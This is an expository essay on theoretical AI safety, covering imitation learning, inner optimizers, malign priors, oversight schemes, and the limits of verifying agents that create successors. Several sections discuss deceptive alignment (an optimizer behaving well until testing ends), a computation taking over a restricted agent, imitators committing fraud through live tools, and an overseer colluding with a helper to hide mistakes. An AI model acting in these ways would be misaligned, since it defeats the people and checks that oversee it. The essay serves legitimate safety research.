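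Computers affect their surroundings as they run. In his 2008 post, Yudkowsky points out that a spinning hard drive exerts a gravitational pull on nearby objects, and that chaotic processes can magnify tiny disturbances. This is a problem for anyone who wants to forbid an AI from having any effect on the world, but less of one for Cohen and Hutter, who need only assume that the director has never noticed such an effect. They argue that engineers design computers to keep unintended effects from interfering with normal operation, so the director is unlikely to come across one by accident.

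A more serious objection is that Model M may require nothing extra, because the director already understands Earth, and Earth contains the computer. Cohen and Hutter reply that an agent choosing between actions must know what would happen if it took each one, including those it will reject. An accurate description of Earth contains only the action that the director actually takes. Suppose the firm's predictor had a perfect model of the office, including the server it runs on. That model would describe the server's memory, but the director would still need a rule, which the laws of physics do not supply, linking each of its possible choices to a change in that memory.

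This shows that Model M is more complex, but not by how much. A predictor that has learned from many technical descriptions of AI systems might need to add very little to its model of Earth to identify its own computer. The argument is therefore strongest when the director has no evidence of outside effects.

### Systems that call tools midway

That condition is reasonable for a predictor that reads an input and returns an answer. But many current systems pause during a job to search the web, run code or launch a helper, then continue with the results. Suppose the firm's predictor looks up steel prices before it forecasts the engineer's choice. Its query reaches a supplier's server, which sends back a price list that improves the forecast. The predictor's choices have then affected something outside it before it has finished.

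Whether this breaks the premise depends on what we count as the computation. A language model runs its network once for each small piece of text it produces. Nothing has to leave the computer during a single run, so the premise can still hold for that run. Over the whole job, however, the system sends queries and receives replies. A goal-directed part that carried information from one step to the next, perhaps in the model's own notes, could learn that some of its choices bring back information.

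The training method also matters. A pure imitator learns from records of what people did. The records may show that an engineer searched for prices and received a list, but the list stays the same whatever the imitator predicts, so its choices in training still have no effect outside. With reinforcement learning on live tools, the system's own queries determine what comes back, and training favours the queries that help. Model N would fit that experience badly. Cohen and Hutter do not claim that their argument covers such systems, and they consider agents trained to plan over the long term a real threat to human survival.

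A director that had learned from live tools might still have only a narrow model of the outside world. It could learn that certain strings of text return price lists without representing the server, the supplier or itself. But Model M would no longer depend on a connection that the director had never observed. A system that sends emails and reads the replies would have evidence about how its messages affect people. The firm can ensure that Cohen and Hutter's argument still applies by sealing the predictor off until it has finished, but the forecasts would then be based on old prices.

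### Hypotheses that contain agents

In Christiano's argument, the agents exist inside the hypotheses that a predictor considers, so training does not need to produce a goal-directed part. The predictor is idealized and uses the Solomonoff prior, which *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) describes as a way to assign a probability to any finite string of symbols. It considers every program that could have produced its data and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, so a program that is 20 bits shorter than another starts with about a million times as much weight.

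Some of these programs describe entire universes, which may contain intelligent beings. As Cohen and Hutter reconstruct the argument, the beings might suspect that a predictor somewhere is simulating them as a possible explanation of its data. They could then broadcast random sequences of observations, hoping to match those data. A few sequences would match by luck, and the predictor would give weight to the universes that produced them because they fit all its data so far. The beings in those universes could then broadcast a well-timed mistake. For example, the firm's predictor might forecast the engineer's choices correctly for years, then make a false forecast that led the firm to build an AI that served the beings.

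Model N doesn't protect against this, because the beings would be deliberately trying to influence a world outside their own. They act through the finished prediction, so they don't need a tool call partway through. But live tools would make the problem worse if the system carried out its own predictions before anyone checked them.

The dispute is about whether a hypothesis of this kind could be simple enough to get much weight. Christiano observes that an ordinary explanation of the data has to specify where in the world they come from as well as how the world works, so another explanation could be shorter. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to pick out the same location, which would add just as much length.

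Cohen and Hutter also offer a simpler alternative to the beings. On Christiano's account, the beings choose what to broadcast by sampling from worlds that are important and open to manipulation. The predictor could instead use the hypothesis that its data come from a random world of that kind, which explains the same observations without the civilization or its scheme. Cohen and Hutter add that intelligence alone would not lead beings to attempt something that takes so many resources and whose success they could never verify. They also argue that if a hypothesis involving such beings really were the simplest explanation of a stream of observations, people should believe that their own experience is produced by demons.

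A defender of Christiano could question whether the alternative is simpler, since it has to define an important and manipulable world directly. A short program might instead specify simple physical laws and leave the beings who evolved under them to work out which worlds were worth influencing. Cohen and Hutter could answer that those beings might do countless other things, so the program would need extra detail to single out this behavior. Neither side has calculated the programs' lengths, and a difference of 20 bits either way would be decisive.

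Another disagreement concerns computing power. The beings would seem to have less of it than the predictor they hope to influence, because the predictor is running their universe. A participant in the discussion of *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* noted that the scheme works only if understanding a predictor well enough to control it takes less power than running it. Someone replied that such gaps are very common, because algorithms for the same problem differ enormously in efficiency. Similarly, a forger can learn which certificates a firm fails to check without being able to run the firm.

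No real system can run every possible program, and Christiano claims only that his argument may apply to the advanced AI people will build. The argument matters more for formal guarantees. Bengio and his colleagues take an exact Bayesian posterior as the target for their Predictor. If hostile hypotheses received enough weight in that posterior, the target would be unsafe, and training the Predictor to match it more closely would not help.

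### Hiding until training ends

Demski and Garrabrant worry that a learned optimizer might behave well only until testing ends, a problem that Evan Hubinger and other researchers call deceptive alignment. These researchers had mainly reinforcement learning in mind, but Cohen and Hutter consider a version for imitators.

Such an optimizer would have to believe that it runs on a machine on Earth, that its outputs in training change the network's parameters (the numbers that determine what the network computes), and that its later outputs will affect the world. Cohen and Hutter argue that none of these beliefs helps it predict people. A part that improves the current prediction doesn't need to represent a world that continues after the next parameter update. It also doesn't need a belief about what "it" is, since existing planning algorithms work without one.

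Their other reply is that the optimizer could not protect itself even if it had these beliefs. To pass training, the network must contain a section that works out what a person would do. The optimizer can help only by approving that section's answer every time, and a constant "yes" would work equally well. Training would therefore tend to reuse the optimizer's parameters for something that improved predictions. The optimizer could not steer the updates, because training adjusts many parameters at once and the optimizer has only one safe choice.

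Cohen and Hutter compare this with a network that learns to name the subject of a picture and the artist behind a recording. If training continues on pictures alone, the network gradually loses its ability to recognize artists. They acknowledge that the argument is not conclusive. Some networks reuse the same parameters in several places, so a hidden optimizer might share parameters with the section that does the imitation. The argument is also weaker if the optimizer's planning makes the network perform better, because training would then tend to preserve it.

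### The smallest circuit

Cohen and Hutter's constant "yes" resembles an idea in *Open question* (Christiano, 2018). Christiano asks whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", an optimizer that solves the problem only because doing so serves its own goals. The circuits are networks of simple logic gates, and an example problem is predicting one person's behaviour to a certain accuracy.

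Christiano suspects that the answer is no. A daemon has to spend some of its gates working out whether it should predict well, and a smaller circuit could skip this reasoning and always predict well. But he could not prove that the smaller circuit always exists. The obvious proof would show how to remove the unnecessary reasoning from a daemon, but cryptographic scrambling could mix the daemon's computations together so thoroughly that no efficient procedure could separate them.

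Christiano thinks the smallest circuit itself matters little in practice, because nearly all realistic training methods strongly favour simple programs, and simple programs need not be efficient. A very short program can describe a powerful search that uses enormous amounts of computation. In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Hubinger explains that most simple goals differ from the ones designers want, so the simplest program may well be deceptive. But a deceptive program has to spend time checking whether training is over, so designers might hope to eliminate it by penalizing computation.

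Hubinger's counterexample shows how this could fail. Suppose a set of tasks is so varied that the smallest circuit for it has to learn. Given a new task, the circuit searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and then runs the policy it finds. Suppose also that on one task the search finds a deceptive policy. Hubinger combines all the tasks into one large task that begins by selecting one of them at random. If there are n equally likely tasks, then for any circuit

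score on the combined task = (score on task 1 + … + score on task n) / n

A circuit reaches a given score on the combined task exactly when its average score on the separate tasks is at least that high. The smallest circuit that reaches the score is therefore the same in both cases, and it runs a deceptive policy whenever the dangerous task comes up.

The designers required the outer circuit to be small but did not require it to search for small policies. Hubinger calls the missing step "forwarding the guarantee". Armstrong found a similar gap in limits on processor time, but here the gap appears within a single computation, even if no agent is looking for it.

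One commenter pointed out that the proof would work equally well for any trait of a policy, not just deception, so the conclusion depends entirely on the assumptions that the smallest circuit learns and that its learning goes wrong somewhere. Another doubted that the fastest program would learn at all, because storing the right policy should be faster than searching for it. Hubinger replied that stored answers take up more space as the number of tasks grows, whereas a learning procedure does not. For example, he doubted that anything could do much better than a standard search method at finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. The second commenter agreed that a table of answers would be too large, but still expected a collection of good shortcuts to beat learning.

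The disagreement suggests that narrow systems are safer in this respect. The firm could probably predict one engineer with a fixed set of rules. To pick up any new employee's habits from a few examples, a system has to learn as it runs, and a guarantee about its training would not automatically cover what it learns later. Hubinger concludes that penalizing computation might be part of a solution to deceptive behaviour but cannot be the whole solution.

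### Characters in language models

A language model that continues human text has to continue the writing of many kinds of people, including honest engineers and forgers. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (Marks, 2024) treats such a model as a simulator of characters rather than a single persistent agent. A character need not share the simulator's aim of predicting text, or have any goals at all, and may last only as long as the text requires it. But Marks thinks a character that pursues a goal might try to gain more of the simulator's capacity.

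Marks argues that a simulator and its other characters may be unable to prove, by inspecting a character's design, that its goals are acceptable. He bases this on the Löbian obstacle, a limit on what formal systems can prove about their own reliability. He proposes instead studying simple simulations and extrapolating from them to more complex ones. Designers could also restrict a simulation by making it less detailed, ending it sooner or running only part of a character. The argument is theoretical and assumes that language models can work as simulators on at least some inputs.

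Three of the arguments that Cohen and Hutter answer involve characters or simulated reasoning. In one, from a short story by Gwern Branwen, a model starts to treat its recent actions as the origin story of a superintelligence, expects the story to end with the AI taking over, and acts accordingly. Cohen and Hutter reply that the model has no reason to prefer this explanation of its data to the true one, which is that people wrote the text. Someone could deliberately prompt the model with such a story, but a human author does not know how to take over the real world, so an accurate imitation of that author would produce a plan that worked only in fiction.

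Another argument, made by Yudkowsky in 2023, is that an imitator that can simulate people working out how to achieve their ends must contain the ability to work this out itself, and that ability might be turned towards gaining control. Cohen and Hutter answer that a planning routine needs a goal, a list of available actions and a model of what those actions do. If the imitator uses the routine to predict how someone would set up a computer factory, the routine may produce a list of emails to send and payments to make. Producing the list doesn't send the emails or make the payments, and the imitator has no reason to use the routine to plan how to control its own memory.

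The remaining argument, from the AI researcher David Krueger, is that doing a task optimally may be a simpler idea than doing it as a person would. An imitator might then learn to do the task optimally, which could involve taking over. Cohen and Hutter object, as in their basic argument, that no person has ever behaved like that. An imitator also has to fit all its data with one model, and a model in which people behave like people in most situations but like perfect optimizers in a few would be needlessly complicated.

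These replies are persuasive about extinction but much less so about ordinary harm, because people know how to commit fraud. If the firm connected an imitator to its email and bank account, and the text called for a dishonest buyer, an accurate imitation could take a bribe and pay the forger. The live tools would let it carry out a plan that had previously existed only in memory. The system would be working as designed but imitating the wrong person, so the harm would not require a hidden optimizer to escape.

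A language model's fluent performance of a character is weak evidence that the model contains an agent with that character's goals, because the model could predict a forger's words without any part of it wanting money. A more informative experiment would identify an internal state that represents the goal, alter it, and check whether the model's choices change in unfamiliar situations. It would also check whether the goal persists once the text no longer calls for the character. A positive result would support the claim that language models contain goal-directed parts, but Cohen and Hutter's reply depends on what those parts believe about their effects on the world, which the experiment would not settle.

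### Limiting what an agent may compute about people

Designers could try to avoid some of these dangers by restricting what a system thinks about. An agent that cannot model people well should find it harder to manipulate them. The restriction has to cover more than data, because a powerful agent could infer a great deal about people from very little. It also has to cover logical information, which is what one computation reveals about the result of another. *Speculations on information under logical uncertainty* (TsviBT, 2016) suggests that a strong theory of uncertainty about computations might help identify when one computation reveals something about another, but expresses doubt that the idea works as stated.

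One scheme would apply this idea to an agent that, for example, looks for a cure for cancer and submits its plans to a human approver. The agent must ask an overseer before it runs any computation. The overseer, which is better than the agent at every computational task, estimates how much the result would improve predictions of the approver's responses. If the improvement would be small, the overseer allows the computation and adds the result to a shared store of knowledge. The overseer is supposed to prevent the store from ever containing enough information to predict the approver. The hope is that if the agent could use the store to make such predictions, the overseer could too.

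The scheme's author came to regard it mainly as an exercise in finding flaws. The most serious is that the agent could ask to run a computation that was itself a superintelligence. The overseer would allow the computation if it seemed unrelated to the approver. The superintelligence would not be bound by the agent's restriction, and could search for outputs that the overseer would wrongly judge harmless and use them to take over the agent.

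The overseer's decisions also leak information, because a refusal reveals that the forbidden computation would have helped to predict the approver. As the store grows, the overseer needs more time to read it, and may use that extra time to find that older entries reveal more than it thought. An overseer that could predict the approver perfectly from the start would learn nothing new from any computation, so it would allow everything. Manipulation may not require a detailed model of people, since a simple learning program with plenty of data about human behaviour might find methods that work.

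Even a perfect version would prevent much useful work, because searching for a plan the approver will accept inevitably reveals something about the approver. The firm's agent could not look for a bridge design its engineer would approve without learning what he considers a good bridge. The overseer could allow a little of this information, but the firm would then have to decide how much is enough to design a bridge but too little to manipulate the engineer.

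### Guarding against inner agents

Another approach is to let inner agents arise but make sure the whole system knows what they know. *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* describes an agent that wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It can think about rockets directly, or simulate an alien civilization and ask for a design. The aliens may have good reasons to supply a working rocket, but they could also put robots on board that would later serve the aliens' goals. An ideal agent could protect itself by learning everything the aliens worked out and using it to judge the design. Christiano's informed overseer needs a similar advantage over the agent it judges.

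The same author's *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system* partly retracts this argument, holding that learning from inner agents probably works in some cases but not all. The post concludes that a maximally efficient agent will contain daemons and spend some of its resources on an "immune system" against them. It describes the agent as a tree, with the main goal at the top and sub-agents with narrower goals on each level below.

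If this is right, the most efficient agents would need some internal oversight just to keep working towards their own goals. But a restricted system does not have to be maximally efficient. The firm could accept a slower predictor that never delegates its thinking to anything with goals, provided someone could verify this.

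## What can be proved about an agent and what it creates

A buyer who pays for a slower predictor because it contains no inner agents will want to verify that it contains none. Ideally, the construction firm's engineers could use a checking program to learn from the predictor's code whether it would ever run an unrestricted agent. People who favour internal oversight want the agent itself to perform a similar check before it launches a helper or builds a successor. Both sides therefore depend on what people or programs can prove about other programs.

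### Why no checker works for every program

In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on itself, then runs forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops otherwise. The checker would be wrong about that program.

A checker that could always tell whether a program will ever run an unrestricted agent would also solve the halting problem for programs that only do arithmetic. Suppose program P tries combinations of whole numbers in a polynomial equation and stops at the first solution. A second program, Q, runs P and launches a known unrestricted agent if P stops. Because P only does arithmetic, it can't run an unrestricted agent of its own, so Q runs one exactly when the equation has a solution. The checker could therefore tell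 whether a solution exists. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no program can do this for every such equation, so no program can tell, for every Q, whether it will launch its agent.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses the same method to show that no program can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever resist correction. Its example is an agent that does something catastrophic if P stops and otherwise idles. Adding a powerful AI overseer does not remove the limit, because if the agents can consult the overseer too, even a checker with the overseer's help cannot decide whether an arbitrary one of them will ever resist correction. Nayebi applies this result to several proposals for supervising advanced AI, including Christiano's amplification and debate between two AIs in front of a judge.

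Rice's theorem generalizes Turing's result to every non-trivial property of what a program computes. Such a property depends only on which outputs the program gives for which inputs, and some programs have it while others lack it. No checker can therefore tell, for every program, whether it will ever name an uncertified mill. The theorem does not directly cover whether a program runs an inner agent, because two predictors could make identical forecasts while only one ran an agent to produce them. That question needs the separate argument from the halting problem.

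Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, applies Rice's theorem to agents. He describes an agent's history as an alternating sequence of actions and perceptions, and a standard of conduct as a set of acceptable histories. An agent meets the standard if, after every acceptable history, its next action keeps the history acceptable whatever it perceives next. Jilk assumes that an acceptable action is always available and that some histories are unacceptable. Some possible agents then meet the standard and others fail it, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can correctly decide, for every agent, whether it meets the standard.

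Theorems of this kind concern a checker that must give the right answer about every program anyone could write, so they do not rule out proofs about a particular program. Jilk himself points out that it is easy to prove that an agent meets the standard if it never does anything. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, conclude from such theorems that 100 per cent guarantees of security are impossible, which is too strong if it is meant to exclude proofs about particular programs.

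### Programs designed to be checked

A checker can avoid the general limit by rejecting every program it cannot verify as safe. It will reject some harmless programs, but it never has to accept a dangerous one. The firm can tell the seller to write a predictor that the checker can verify, so it doesn't have to assess every possible predictor.

Limiting a program's running time makes it easier to check. If a program makes no random choices and must finish within a million steps, an engineer can learn what it does with a given input by running it. Random choices make this much harder. A program that tosses one coin at each of 1,000 steps has 2^1000 possible runs, or about 10^301. What the program can do with that input is still decidable, because the engineer could in principle examine every run, but no computer could finish examining them all.

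Designers can also use a programming language in which every program halts, such as one that allows a loop only if the program fixes the number of repetitions before the loop begins. This guarantees that every run ends, but it may not settle a question about infinitely many inputs. For example, a program that tests whether its input solves a certain equation always halts, but finding out whether it ever outputs "yes" requires finding out whether the equation has a solution.

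For questions like these, the firm could require the seller to supply a proof with the program. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, but a simple program can check each step of a finished one. Some restrictions make the proof almost trivial. Suppose the steel-buying helper can return only a number from 1 to 12, and a separate program turns that number into the name of an approved mill. An engineer who doesn't know how the helper chooses can still prove that the firm will never order from any other mill. But this proof doesn't show whether the helper contains an agent.

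Proofs about more capable agents would take much more work. Jilk notes that developers would have to produce a new proof every time they changed the agent's code. If the agent learned, the proof would also have to cover every sequence of experiences it might learn from. Engineers can verify microprocessors because people have built them before and know what they have to do, but nobody has a stable specification for a general intelligence.

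Jilk considers an arrangement that is easier to verify, which he calls a deontological governor. It is a separate program between the agent and its actuators, the parts that act on the world. The governor receives the agent's history and proposed next action. If the action breaks the rules, the governor substitutes one that doesn't. Developers would have to verify only the governor and its installation, and the proof would remain valid however the agent changed or learned. The rules would also have to forbid the agent from tampering with the governor.

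This design restricts the agent's actions and also places a judge inside the larger system, so either side of the dispute could adopt it. But when the agent wants to create another agent, the governor would have to verify that the new agent's code would never break the rules, which no program can do in general. Jilk suggests requiring every successor to use the same governor, but the successor would then need the same inputs and outputs, with the same meanings. A governor that checks steel orders could not supervise a helper that operates cranes. Jilk also doubts that a program could always recognize whether a series of actions amounted to installing the governor properly.

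### Proofs about agents that create agents

Nayebi tries to prove more by specifying how the agent makes decisions. His agent scores itself separately on five things:

1. whether it waits for human approval before acting
2. whether it preserves people's access to the off switch
3. whether its messages are true
4. how little it affects its ability to pursue other goals, as in Turner and colleagues' impact penalty
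5. how well it does its task

The agent adds up the scores with weights that make the safety measures dominate. The proof that it defers to people is fairly direct. Waiting for approval earns 1 on the measure with the largest weight, while acting without approval or switching itself off earns −1. No gain on the other measures, including success at the task, can make up the difference, so under the best policy the agent always waits.

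An overseer still has to give sensible answers. Nayebi proves that an agent can defer perfectly to its overseer and still do harm, for example if the overseer approves everything. If the firm's engineer signed every order without reading it, an agent of this kind would ask his permission and then buy the forged steel.

Nayebi extends the result to agents that act over many rounds and can start sub-agents. His definition of a correctable agent requires every sub-agent it starts to remain correctable. To meet this requirement, he stipulates that the command for starting a sub-agent copies all five measures into it. He therefore assumes that safety passes from parent to sub-agent and does not derive it from the parent's motives. This assumption is reasonable for sub-agents that the firm's own system launches, since engineers can write the launch command. But it doesn't cover a program that the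 agent writes and somebody else runs, or a learned optimizer inside the agent. For these, the firm depends on the overseer noticing what he has approved.

The many-round theorem also allows for small errors in how the agent has learned the five measures and in how well it plans. Its bound on the chance of a safety failure is

error × a factor for the safety margins × (1 + γ^−1 + γ^−2 + … + γ^−(T−1))

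where T is the number of rounds and γ, which is less than 1, is the weight the agent gives to each round relative to the one before. The last factor grows exponentially. If γ is 0.9, it is about 340,000 after 100 rounds and about 13 billion after 200. The learned measures would have to be extraordinarily accurate for the bound to mean much over a long job. The proof also needs either steep discounting of later rounds or a cap on rewards. Nayebi acknowledges that current signals for honesty and low impact work on conversations of about 4,000 tokens, and that agents which use tools for hours will need much richer data.

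Nayebi sees three options for agents that someone may have tampered with: restricting agents to a class that a program can check, accepting statistical guarantees, or relying on layers of incentives, detection and response. He thinks people are unlikely to restrict the class of agents, so he pursues the other two. Someone who favours restriction could answer that this is a prediction about what developers will accept, and that the firm can still refuse to buy an agent it cannot check.

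Nayebi offers a guarantee for arbitrary agents over a fixed number of steps. A checker repeatedly runs the agent in a simulated environment, adds noise to the results to protect private data, and averages them. The checker's running time grows only polynomially with the length of the code, so the method could be practical. However, Nayebi defines a safe agent as one with zero chance of breaking the rules within those steps, while his test passes any agent whose estimated chance is below a quarter. With enough runs, the test would usually pass an agent that broke the rules one time in ten.

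A stricter threshold would help, but engineers cannot distinguish a very rare failure from an impossible one by sampling, however many runs they test. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent fails in fewer than one run in a million, they would need about three million runs without a failure. They would also need the simulated environment to resemble the one the agent will work in.

### What a time limit restricts

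A limit on steps bounds how large a simulation a program can run, but it doesn't determine what the program simulates. Suppose the firm's predictor may take 10^15 steps for each forecast, and an unrestricted agent, the kind the firm wanted to exclude, needs 10^9 steps to choose an action. Even if simulating the agent takes ten times as many steps as running it directly, the predictor could simulate 100,000 of its choices before reaching the limit.

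Engineers could exclude such agents with a time limit only if they knew the fewest steps in which one could do harm. Nobody knows this number, and a limit certain to be low enough might leave no time for a useful forecast. Hubinger's argument about minimal circuits suggests that requiring a small program doesn't help much either.

Marks suggests ending a simulation early, but this can still stop a simulator from completing some programs. He would measure a simulator's capability by the longest program it can run, with each program written in its shortest possible form. But he warns that a simulated agent's abilities may increase abruptly once the simulation becomes complex enough. If so, an agent that seemed harmless in a small simulation could behave very differently in a slightly larger one.

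### Why testing cannot establish trust

A fixed-length test also doesn't establish what an agent will do after the test ends. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a program should only ever print 1, but one short line of code could count to 9^(9^9), a number with about 370 million digits, before printing a catastrophic 0. Raising the last 9 to the power of another 9 would take only a couple of extra characters and make the original count negligible by comparison.

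The Busy Beaver function gives the longest time that any program of a given size can run before halting. No program can compute this function, because a tester who knew its values could solve the halting problem. Any computable rule for how long to test a program therefore gives too short a time for some programs that eventually halt.

Trusting only fast programs does not avoid the problem. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a slightly longer program can make a strategy's already long wait even longer. Counting takes little work at each step, so a program can respond quickly every time and still postpone its failure almost indefinitely.

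Testers might instead pretend to end testing many times, so that an agent could never be sure it had really been deployed. Demski and Garrabrant expect this to work poorly. Machine learning normally aims for good average performance, but a hostile optimizer could fail just once, at the moment when failure would do the most damage. Telling the agent which moments matter most would not help, because the test works only if the agent can't recognize them.

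People who favour restriction see the limits of testing as a reason to write programs that a checker can follow. Their opponents would place an overseer where it can examine the agent's reasoning. But requiring that overseer to be certain before it approves a successor creates another problem.

### The Löbian obstacle

Consider an agent that acts only if it can prove, using a set of axioms and rules of inference called T, that the action is safe. Before it can build a successor that follows the same policy, it has to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe.

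Delegation is useful largely because the successor will handle situations the agent has not foreseen, so the agent cannot simply list the successor's actions and check each one. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone who plans a driving route through a new city and leaves the details to their future self. Similarly, the firm's agent needs to know that its successor will choose safe suppliers without knowing which ones.

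The parent knows that if its successor takes an action, the successor has proved in T that the action is safe. To conclude that the action really is safe, the parent needs the principle that whatever T proves is true. Let □φ mean "T proves φ". The parent then needs to prove, for every action b,

□(b is safe) → b is safe

The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 why T cannot supply this principle in general. By Löb's theorem, if T proves □φ → φ, then T also proves φ. The proof uses a self-referential statement ψ, which is equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ":

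1. T proves that ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ.
2. T proves □ψ → □φ. If T proves ψ, it can also prove that it has done so, and can then use the equivalence to prove φ.
3. We assume that T proves □φ → φ. Combined with step 2, this gives □ψ → φ.
4. Step 3 is the statement that ψ is equivalent to, so T proves ψ.
5. T can check this proof, so it also proves □ψ.
6. Steps 3 and 5 together give φ.

An agent that reasons in a formal system T can trust every proof its successor makes in T only if it can prove that whatever T proves is true. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this about a given statement only if it can already prove the statement itself. The parent can therefore accept its successor's judgement that an action is safe only if it could already have proved this itself. If T proved the principle for every statement, including "0 = 1", it would also prove that 0 equals 1, and its proofs would be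 useless because it could prove any statement, true or false. This is called the Löbian obstacle. Marks applies it to simulated characters because he treats simulating an optimizer as creating one.

The obstacle is more serious for an agent that checks its own successors than for people who check an agent. Engineers who believe that the axioms of T are true can use that belief to verify any agent that acts on proofs in T, without needing T to prove its own reliability. The obstacle applies only to agents that insist on proof, and no existing language-model agent does. Demski and Garrabrant don't expect future AI systems to be written in formal logic. They see the obstacle as a sign that people lack the basic concepts needed to describe how an agent could trust a more capable one.

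### When a claim makes itself true

Löb's theorem can also help programs trust each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) considers programs that read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. One such program cooperates if it finds a proof, within a length limit, that the other program will cooperate. Two copies of this program cooperate with each other if the limit is high enough. Each copy's proof seems to depend on the other finding one first, but a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length shows that both searches succeed.

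This would be useful if the firm's agent and its helper were cooperating to finish the bridge. But an overseer and a helper that could read each other's code might reach the same kind of agreement to hide each other's mistakes. Limiting the length of proofs might not prevent this.

*Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) describes a related danger for any policy that trusts its own verification. If the policy can conclude that a claim would be correct once accepted, it will accept the claim. Someone could exploit this by designing a risky claim that becomes true when the policy accepts it. Suppose a mill promises to drop all its other customers if a firm's checker approves the claim "this mill supplies only us." Approval would make the claim true without giving the firm any reason to trust the mill's steel.

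### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest solution is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic plus some facts about bridges, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same principle about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₃ can trust a successor that reasons in T₂, which can trust one that reasons in T₁. A weaker theory leaves the successor less able to trust agents it creates, though it need not make the successor slower or less skilful at its work.

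This may be enough for helpers that an agent launches. Claude Code's default limit is three layers of nesting, so an orchestrator that reasoned in T₃ could in principle trust every layer below it. Even a chain a hundred generations long would need to start only from T₁₀₀. An agent that keeps improving itself indefinitely poses a difficulty, because a chain that starts from any such theory will eventually reach T₀.

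In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) tries to avoid this decline by using assertibility in place of truth. All his agents reason in the same formal system, and each has criteria for when it may act. The criteria appear to become stricter for later agents, so each agent can accept its successor's actions. But they depend on quantities with no definite values, so in practice the criteria are equivalent from one agent to the next. Weaver suggests thinking of the first quantity as an unspecified, very large number. He admits that the system is nonstandard and doubts that the problem as currently posed has a standard solution. Jilk objects that solutions of this kind always limit what the agent or its successors can do.

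Designers could also give the parent a fixed rule that it may build only agents that act on proofs in T and follow the same rule. The parent would have to recognize that a successor met this description, but it would not have to prove that T was reliable, because the engineers would decide that. The disadvantage is that no later agent could adopt better axioms, even if it had good reasons to. This restriction amounts to a logical version of the shared governor, and it replaces a judgement that an internal overseer could not safely make.

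Another approach is to change how an agent reasons about its own knowledge. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow statements that refer to themselves. Models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy often rely on these logics. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid this problem and are meant to still describe human-like knowledge and belief reasonably well.

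Researchers have also tried replacing proof with probability. An agent might be satisfied if its successor's estimates were likely to be accurate, even if it could not prove that they were. The derivation of Löb's theorem does not carry over directly, partly because uncertainty accumulates over several steps, whereas a proof stays certain throughout. Someone who is 99 per cent sure of A, and 99 per cent sure that A implies B, may be only 98 per cent sure of B.

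### Putting things off forever

An agent could also trust its future self without reason. Demski and Garrabrant warn that such agents tend to be consistent but untrustworthy, and may put off a task forever because they can always do it later. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox.

Suppose the firm's agent must inspect a bridge at some point but has no deadline. Each day, it prefers to wait until tomorrow, as long as it believes the inspection will eventually happen. It knows that tomorrow's version will either inspect the bridge or postpone again, and will postpone only if it also believes the inspection will eventually happen. Today's version trusts that belief and does nothing. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever inspects the bridge.

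A deadline would solve this problem, since the last version would have no successor to rely on. It would also limit the question to a fixed number of steps, which is much easier to check. But an agent that works indefinitely needs some other reason to trust its successors, one strong enough to justify delegation without the blanket trust in its own proofs that Löb's theorem rules out. Demski and Garrabrant said in 2019 that the existing results applied only to limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good enough outcome.

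### Newer results on self-trust

Researchers have continued to work on this problem under the name "tiling", because an agent might fill the future with versions of itself. In 2025 Demski, Hsia and Rapoport proved a tiling theorem for an agent that chooses a policy in advance and does not revise it after each observation. Such an agent never expects to do better by modifying itself than by taking the best action that leaves it unchanged. The theorem assumes that the agent's initial beliefs are coherent. It also assumes that the agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, which no physical agent could.

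*Tiling Without Omniscience* (2026), a web note that has not been peer reviewed, tries to remove that condition. It shows that if one of the theorem's assumptions is wrong by at most ε, the agent expects to gain at most ε by modifying itself. For an agent that keeps learning, the note argues that the average error eventually shrinks to zero. This argument needs a further assumption about how the probabilities of different choices are related, unless we accept less than the best possible performance or require the agent to explore its environment.

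An agent's average error can shrink to zero even if it makes infinitely many mistakes, for example at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. A single bad modification could remove its safeguards. Exploration carries a similar risk if the agent has to try dangerous actions to learn about them.

Even the original theorem would not be enough for the firm. It gives an agent reason to keep its way of making decisions, whatever its goals are. If the firm's agent cared only about cost, it could tile perfectly and keep buying from the forger. An agent that has to preserve its safeguards through many generations may need self-trust, but the safeguards have to be right to begin with.

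### What a proof about code leaves out

Every proof about an agent needs an exact statement of what it must show. The halting argument needed only one example of an unrestricted agent, but a useful checker would have to recognize all of them. Armstrong's example of a pile of rocks that might be a computer shows that no one is close to a suitable definition of an agent. Even an engineer who can inspect every step of a program that runs for only a thousand steps still has to decide whether those steps include an agent.

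Designers can avoid this by proving something easier to define, such as that a predictor has no network connection or that it can output only the names of approved mills. These properties may make an inner agent harmless, but they don't rule one out. The firm would then be relying on the limit on outputs, and the proof would no longer protect the firm if it connected the predictor to anything else.

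The same problem affects proofs about internal oversight. Jilk imagines a component within an agent that reports whether the agent's choices are good or bad. If the developers build the component to always report "good", they can easily prove that it does so, and the agent then has "provably good intentions" even though its conduct depends entirely on everything else. The example is deliberately trivial, but Jilk makes a similar criticism of more serious designs that verify an agent's high-level decisions and leave perception and action to unverified parts. A proof that the firm's agent never decides to buy forged steel would be worthless if its vision system could not recognize a forgery.

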